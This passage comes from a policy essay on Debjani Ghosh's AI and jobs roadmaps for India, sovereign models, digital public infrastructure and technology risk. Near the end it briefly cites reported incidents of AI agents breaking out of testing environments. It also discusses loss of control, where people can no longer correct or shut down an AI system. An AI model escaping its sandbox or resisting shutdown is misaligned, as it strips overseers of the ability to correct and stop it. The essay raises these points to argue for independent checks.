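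The headline figure in Ghosh's foreword, "up to 4 million new opportunities", is the least supported number in the roadmap. The good scenario adds 2 to 2.5 million technology jobs and 0.6 to 1.1 million customer service jobs to the 2023 totals, a gain of 3.6 million at most. Four million is the difference between the bad and good scenarios for technology jobs, 6 million and 10 million, which may be where the figure came from. It could also be the number of new jobs before subtracting lost ones, but the roadmap doesn't give that number. In Anand S's account of Ghosh's talk six months later, the potential gain is 2 million, which fits the estimates much better.

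Subrahmanyam said the 2 million jobs at risk probably supported another 20 to 30 million people through workers' spending, according to Rediff's *AI Threat* (2025). Lost wages do hurt shops, drivers and landlords, but an estimate of 10 to 15 people per job needs evidence, and he described it only as probable.

The roadmap also puts technology services at 13% of India's total workforce, which cannot be right, since it counts about 400 million people in informal work alone. It cites a World Economic Forum projection of 69 million new roles and 83 million disrupted ones as part of an optimistic case, though that projection has more roles disrupted than created.

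### What the roadmap recommends, and who has acted on it

The main recommendation is an India AI Talent Mission, a single national programme to replace schemes run by different ministries. It would put AI into school and university courses, attract researchers from abroad and retrain current workers. It would also work with the existing IndiaAI Mission on shared datasets and models, and on giving students and start-ups access to computing power.

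The case for more researchers is fairly strong. India produces fewer than 500 AI-related PhDs a year, the main fellowship scheme pays for only 100, and nearly 44% of the country's top AI researchers work abroad. The roadmap proposes research grants, competitive salaries, a special visa and priority access to computers for those who return.

The roadmap gives much less attention to retraining, although it matters most to the people whose jobs are at risk. Its one short paragraph on the subject mainly suggests flexible master's and doctoral programmes, though first-line support agents are unlikely to need a doctorate in AI. The roadmap notes that a scheme run with Microsoft enrolled 1.86 million undergraduates in virtual internships but that few finished, which is a reason to be careful about training targets that count enrolments. It doesn't give a budget for the mission or the number of workers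 to retrain.

The makeup of its expert council may explain some of this. Six of the seven members came from companies (IBM, Infosys, Tech Mahindra, LTIMindtree, Teleperformance and BCG), and the seventh worked for NITI Aayog. These companies know well which tasks AI can take over, but they also decide whether to keep hiring junior staff, and nobody on the council represented the workers. The Manufacturing Frontier's *AI Can Create up to 4 million new jobs*, which carries the launch announcement, presents the industry's involvement as a strength.

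Padaki and Roychoudhury made a different criticism in the Financial Express. They thought two of the Hub's reports offered a starting framework but overlooked the possibility of providing AI as digital public infrastructure, a shared public system that anyone can build on, like India's identity and payment systems. Small firms would benefit because they could use AI without buying it from a large supplier. The Hub has since published a roadmap on digital public infrastructure, which NITI Aayog lists as *DPI@2047 for Viksit Bharat*.

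There is no good public evidence that a ministry or state has adopted the Talent Mission or any other major recommendation from the Hub. Maharashtra's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, unveiled its manufacturing roadmap, and the national commerce minister unveiled the one on technology services, according to KNN India's *NITI Aayog Unveils 10-Year Roadmap For Tech Services Sector* (2026). These launches show that the Hub can briefly get ministers' attention, but adoption would mean a budget line, a changed rule or a state programme that cites the report.

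### Technology services and data centres

NITI Aayog's February 2026 roadmap, *India's Technology Services*, covers the same industry but focuses on revenue instead of jobs. It sets a target of raising annual revenue from $265 billion to $750–850 billion by 2035. Indian firms have mostly sold the time of workers who cost less than those in richer countries. NITI Aayog expects AI to undermine that model and wants firms to sell results, software products and AI agents instead, according to IANS's *India's technology services sector can scale to $750–850 billion by 2035*.

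The target requires growth of about 11–12% a year for ten years. Four months earlier, the Hub's own jobs roadmap had assumed at most 9%, which would bring the industry to about $630 billion. *AI and the Future of India's Technology Services Industry*, a review by the Indian policy institute IMPRI, notes that the roadmap itself finds a gap of $250–300 billion between the target and the industry's current path. That path means growth of about 7% a year, and the industry has grown more slowly than that since 2022.

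Ghosh is still confident. She told Carnegie India that people had written the industry off many times and that it had always proved them wrong. It has survived earlier changes in technology, but surviving another would be much easier than growing at more than twice its recent rate. Even if the industry grew that fast, it might not add many jobs, because a firm that sells software or results can raise its revenue without hiring in proportion.

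The data centre framework of October 2026 is more modest and perhaps more useful. Companies had already planned more than 6,500 megawatts of new capacity around Mumbai, Hyderabad and Chennai, according to the jobs roadmap, and state governments must manage the demand for land, power and water. The framework is meant to help states assess these projects and plan for sustainable growth, according to Hindustan Times' *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to ensure sustainability* (2026). It also recommends a single digital system to coordinate approvals and track clearances. The benefit of such a system depends on whether officials use it to consider a project's power and water needs together or just to approve projects faster.

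### The summit working group and the Global AI Impact Commons

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of international meetings on AI. Ghosh co-chaired its working group on AI for economic growth and social good with the Netherlands and Indonesia. She told Carnegie India that the group worked on one problem, how countries can get real benefits from AI across a whole population. Rich and poor countries mostly agreed, she said, because none had solved it yet.

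The group found that almost everyone in the room meant something different by "impact". Some counted a pilot project as impact. The group decided that a project should count only if it had improved people's lives in some specific way, such as by improving their livelihoods or helping them live longer, healthier lives, and that it should start from a problem instead of a technology. While at Intel, Ghosh had made a similar argument about digital literacy.

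The main product was the Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary platform where governments share projects that have worked so that others can copy them. It is in effect an international version of the Hub's repository. It opened at the summit with over 80 stories from more than 30 countries, on subjects from agriculture to the courts. Ghosh said the group had to be very selective because many submissions described a clever invention without showing that it had helped anyone.

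That was a sensible filter, but governments have little reason to submit projects that failed. A health ministry choosing a diagnostic tool might read about the district where it worked but not about the three where staff stopped using it. Accounts of failed projects would often be more useful to a country with a small budget.

Asked how she would know in five years whether the Commons had worked, Ghosh said she would look mainly at how many countries adopt projects from it and how many contribute their own. She gave no numbers for either. Both are reasonable early signs, but they measure use of the platform. Her own group had just agreed that impact means a change in people's lives, and a country could adopt a project without that happening.

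Safety was a smaller part of this work. The first summit in the series, in Britain in 2023, was about the risks of advanced AI, while Ghosh's group treated safety mainly as a condition for using AI widely. She said people should not have to think about the AI they use "as long as it is safe", and that the group had discussed how to build trust in systems that run in the background. The Commons can help build that trust only if its entries include what went wrong and how people noticed.

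## What she argues about AI in India

Ghosh's main arguments about AI concern whether India should build its own models, what work AI will leave for people, how it can reach the whole population, and how to prepare for the harm it may do. She made most of them in her Mussoorie talk of April 2026 and in an interview that Carnegie India published on 2 July. The record of the talk is a write-up by an attendee, Anand S, which contains at least one error. The interview transcript is machine-generated and carries a warning about mistakes.

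### Should India build its own models?

In the July interview, Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India suggested that India's advantage lay both in deploying AI to a huge population and in research on the most capable models. Ghosh disliked any framing that set one against the other, saying, "We have to do both. Period."

She argued that without frontier research, India would supply data to foreign companies and then buy back the intelligence they made from it. It would also depend on imported AI, and a cut-off would disrupt hospitals, schools, ministries and businesses all at once if they had built AI into their daily work. She also wanted models that reflected Indian culture and values, and was "dead against" spreading AI without the means to control what flows through it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this was a broader ambition than the government's "AI diffusion" strategy, which a press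 release earlier in the year had described and which centred on deploying applications.

Indian users have already lost access to some American AI models. TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that Indian users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, but only the original participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's software-security programme, could use Mythos 5. Ghosh named Claude, which Anthropic makes, as the AI application she used most. She said she hoped a cut-off would never happen, so she may have recorded the interview before the order.

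Three months earlier she seemed to hold a different view. "Why do we want a sovereign model?" she asked in Mussoorie, according to Anand S. She said it didn't matter which model an application used, because sovereignty belonged at the data layer. According to The Goan's *India's AI pivot* (2026), she and V. Anantha Nageswaran, India's chief economic adviser, argued in a Mint column later that month that the global race was moving from building frontier models to getting whole economies to use them.

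These positions can be partly reconciled. A ministry that controls its data and uses open standards can replace one model with another, so a model's nationality hardly matters for a single project. But the ministry still needs at least one model that nobody can take away, as she argued in July. Her April talk also supported both positions, since one of its eight trends was that success requires strength in energy, computing, models and applications together.

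Taken literally, though, the two remarks conflict, and either she changed her mind or the write-up lost a qualification. The July position is stronger, because keeping data in India would not have helped anyone whose model stopped working on 12 June. ThePrint's *India is mistaking data localisation for digital sovereignty* (2026) makes a related objection, that storing data inside the country is no longer enough to control it.

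Ghosh said in the interview that her article on the subject had come out that morning. It was probably "India shouldn't shy away from frontier AI", which appeared on the Hub's list of articles between late May and August, though NITI Aayog doesn't name the author there.

The main objection to building frontier models is cost. The government's IndiaAI Mission has about $1.2 billion to spend over five years, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $91 billion in capital spending in 2025, according to Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026). Alphabet therefore spent the equivalent of the mission's five-year budget about every five days. The mission has assembled a shared pool of more than 34,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, according to an essay in ThePrint. OpenAI reportedly used over 100,000 to train GPT-6 Astra (Prabhu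 and Mathur, *India's AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models*, 2026).

After the June order, some people in India proposed a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. That would be about twenty times the IndiaAI Mission's average annual spending, but about one-eighteenth of Alphabet's 2025 figure.

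Ghosh could reply that India needs only something good enough to fall back on, not models that match the best American ones. But in the interview she didn't say how good it would have to be, which heavily affects the cost. Asked where she would put the next wave of AI investment, she said "across the stack". She gave better advice for a budget of this size in April, when an officer asked what a country with limited money should do and she recommended choosing five things and going "all in".

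Keeping capable open models on computers in India would be a cheaper way to guard against a cut-off, because a foreign government can't recall a file that an Indian agency has already downloaded. Takshashila favours open-source models and wide use, and The Next Web reported calls to use Chinese models too. Downloaded models wouldn't satisfy Ghosh's wish for models built in India, and they would become dated unless someone kept releasing or training new ones. India would also still depend on foreign hardware, because it imports every GPU it uses. Ghosh acknowledged this kind of dependence in April when she told the officers that sovereignty "has to come with trusted alliances".

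Others have reached similar conclusions. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) considers complete sovereignty unrealistic for most countries but does not think this forces them to depend on the United States or China. Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, recommended expanding the use of existing applications and investing selectively in frontier AI, according to Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026). His position is compatible with Ghosh's "both" if she accepts a small frontier programme.

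A senior US official also warned countries against rebuilding whole technology stacks at great expense, Kulkarni (2026) reported on 30 June in *US Official Urges Nations Not To Re-Invent AI Stack*. The warning about cost was fair, but the US government had cut off foreign users less than three weeks earlier.

### Work as a "human sandwich"

Ghosh expects people to start and finish a task while AI does the middle. She called this the "human sandwich", a phrase she thought came from the technology writer Dan Shipper, and gave her own research process as an example. She first tells the AI what problem she wants to solve, what to avoid and what standard of proof she expects. The AI then gathers and analyses the material. Finally, she verifies the results, decides what they mean and works out her argument.

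In her view, this would move India's technology companies from selling cheap labour to selling intelligence and then judgement, for which clients pay more. She connects this to Viksit Bharat 2047, the government's goal of making India a developed country by the centenary of independence. She thinks average income per person has to reach $15,000–18,000 by then, at least five times today's level, and that small improvements to existing jobs won't be enough. She therefore sees AI as bringing "redesign" instead of replacement.

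Employers can still need fewer people for a redesigned job. Suppose an analyst who used to spend ten hours on a report now spends one hour framing it and two checking it. The analyst can produce more than three reports in the time one used to take, so the employer will need as many analysts as before only if clients want more than three times as many reports. Lower prices may well increase demand, but Ghosh gave no reason to expect it to grow that much.

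Her own examples from April were less encouraging. According to Anand S., she described highly automated Chinese factories, one making cars with about 50 people and another making phones with about 100. She told the officers that data entry had employed millions and that the new jobs did not, because they were "all hyper-specialized". She had looked all over India for an institute teaching haptic engineering, the design of devices that reproduce touch, and found one with a laboratory but no course.

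The human share of a task may also keep shrinking. In the same talk, she imagined asking an AI agent to prepare for a spinach and cheese dish. It would find a recipe, check her kitchen, choose a delivery slot and fill the basket. She hadn't let it pay, because that still scared her, so the person's only jobs were to state a wish and approve the payment. Employers will want to remove checks in much the same way when a task is routine and mistakes do little harm.

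Checks are harder to give up where mistakes have serious consequences. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) cites a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents broke out of their testing environments, and calls for independent checks on such systems. Ghosh's model of work therefore seems most secure for experienced people in high-stakes jobs, and offers much less to a first-line support agent, whose work is mostly the middle of the sandwich.

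It also depends on people knowing enough to check the AI. Ghosh asked whether India was training children to judge a machine's answers, and called for large-scale retraining. But beginners will get less practice if AI does the middle part, a problem that the Hub's jobs roadmap left open. The title of another article on NITI Aayog's list warns that entry-level jobs may become scarce.

### Lessons from Aadhaar and UPI

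Ghosh's model for bringing AI to farmers, small businesses and district hospitals is India's digital public infrastructure, especially Aadhaar, the national identity system, and UPI, the payment system. In the Carnegie India interview she said that the designers of all these systems started with a problem people cared about rather than with the technology. They then built a small set of shared components and let others develop services on top. They also kept the systems simple to use. Her example was the QR code, which anyone with a phone can scan with little training.

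She wants AI developers to do the same. In her view, farmers should not have to change their daily routines to suit an app, and companies should not design an elaborate product for rich users and then give everyone else a reduced version. She thinks the best AI is invisible to its users, but says they would still need basic training in safe use and good enough connections.

This is good advice about adoption. But Aadhaar is simple only to its users, and it relies on a huge database of fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Its failures are fairly easy to notice. If a ration shop's fingerprint reader rejects a labourer with worn hands, both the labourer and the shopkeeper can see the failure. UPI is even easier to check, because the money either arrives or doesn't.

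An AI system that ranks loan applicants or flags suspicious welfare claims is hard to challenge because the applicant sees a refusal and may not know that a model was involved. In April, Ghosh urged officials to use AI to anticipate problems instead of only describing what had already happened. Prediction makes decisions even harder to challenge, since disproving a forecast is much harder than producing documents to correct a wrong record.

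Ghosh says invisible AI must be safe, but this condition leaves open how anyone would check its safety. One practical answer could draw on the duties on explanations and complaints in NASSCOM's 2023 guidelines. A government could build both duties into the shared infrastructure by requiring every service that used AI for an important decision to notify the person, record the reason and offer an appeal to an official who could reverse the decision. The AI could remain invisible the rest of the time.

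Individual appeals won't reveal every fault, because a system can treat a whole group badly without any one member being able to tell. Detecting such faults requires outside testing. Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, argued that India needs to measure AI's impact properly and called for independent evaluation. This would fit Ghosh's insistence on starting from the problem, since an evaluator could check whether the service had solved it.

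### Biotechnology, resilience and loss of control

Although most of her public work is about AI, Ghosh told the officers in Mussoorie that biotechnology would be "way bigger". She called it the next general-purpose technology, one that changes most of the economy as electricity did. Sequencing a human genome cost about $3 billion in 2003 and now costs about $600. Beyond medicine, companies are trying out self-healing materials for aircraft and roads. She also thinks India's vaccine industry gives it a head start, according to Anand S.

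The estimates in her talk don't support the claim that biotechnology will be far bigger than AI, at least for the next decade. The world's bioeconomy would be worth over $16 trillion by 2035, roughly the bottom of the range given for AI. The two figures measure different things, since the first is the size of a sector and the second is the value that AI adds across many sectors. She may be right over a longer period, but progress in biology will also depend partly on AI, so it may become difficult to separate the two technologies' contributions.

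She also worries about biotechnology as a weapon, saying "The future of warfare is biowarfare." In Anand S's paraphrase, she asked how to govern tools that could cure haemophilia or engineer a pathogen, and said people needed to start thinking about it now.

Ghosh's general approach to risk gives little weight to prevention. She said she had stopped using the word "cybersecurity" because she no longer believed in security. In her view, someone will misuse technology whatever a government does, so governments should concentrate on recovering quickly. She thought India's biggest weakness was a lack of common standards. When she asked officers whether they bought technology using their own department's processes, they all raised their hands. Systems bought that way often can't work together, and she said this made the country far more vulnerable.

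Her argument works well for a power grid or a payment network, where backups and practised repairs can limit a disaster to a few hours of disruption. It works less well for an engineered pathogen. Early detection, spare hospital beds and fast vaccine production would save many lives, and India's vaccine makers could help a great deal, but these measures can't undo the deaths that occur before a vaccine arrives.

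The argument also moves too quickly from the claim that some people will attempt harm to the claim that prevention is futile. Checks on synthetic DNA orders would be well worth having even if they stopped only half of all attempts. India needs both prevention and recovery, and should spend more on prevention where the damage would be permanent.

Loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down an advanced AI system, is another harm that might be permanent. Ghosh did not discuss it in the July interview, and it does not appear in Anand S's account of the April talk. IANS reported that her November 2026 remarks were about leaders using AI to benefit citizens. She came closest to the subject when Carnegie India asked what made her optimistic. She said that behind every smart algorithm was a smarter man or woman, and that she would lose her optimism "the day that goes away", but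 she did not say what India should do if that happened.

Her role may partly explain this. The AI Impact Summit had a separate working group on safe and trusted AI, co-chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, one of the two authors who called for checks on AI agents. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts also said that wider adoption was a more immediate concern for India than existential risk, because the country was not yet pushing the AI frontier. That reason would weaken if India followed Ghosh's advice and built its own frontier models. It is already incomplete, because an Indian bank or ministry can deploy a foreign agent that behaves in ways nobody intended. Recovery would then depend on whether staff could still switch the agent off.
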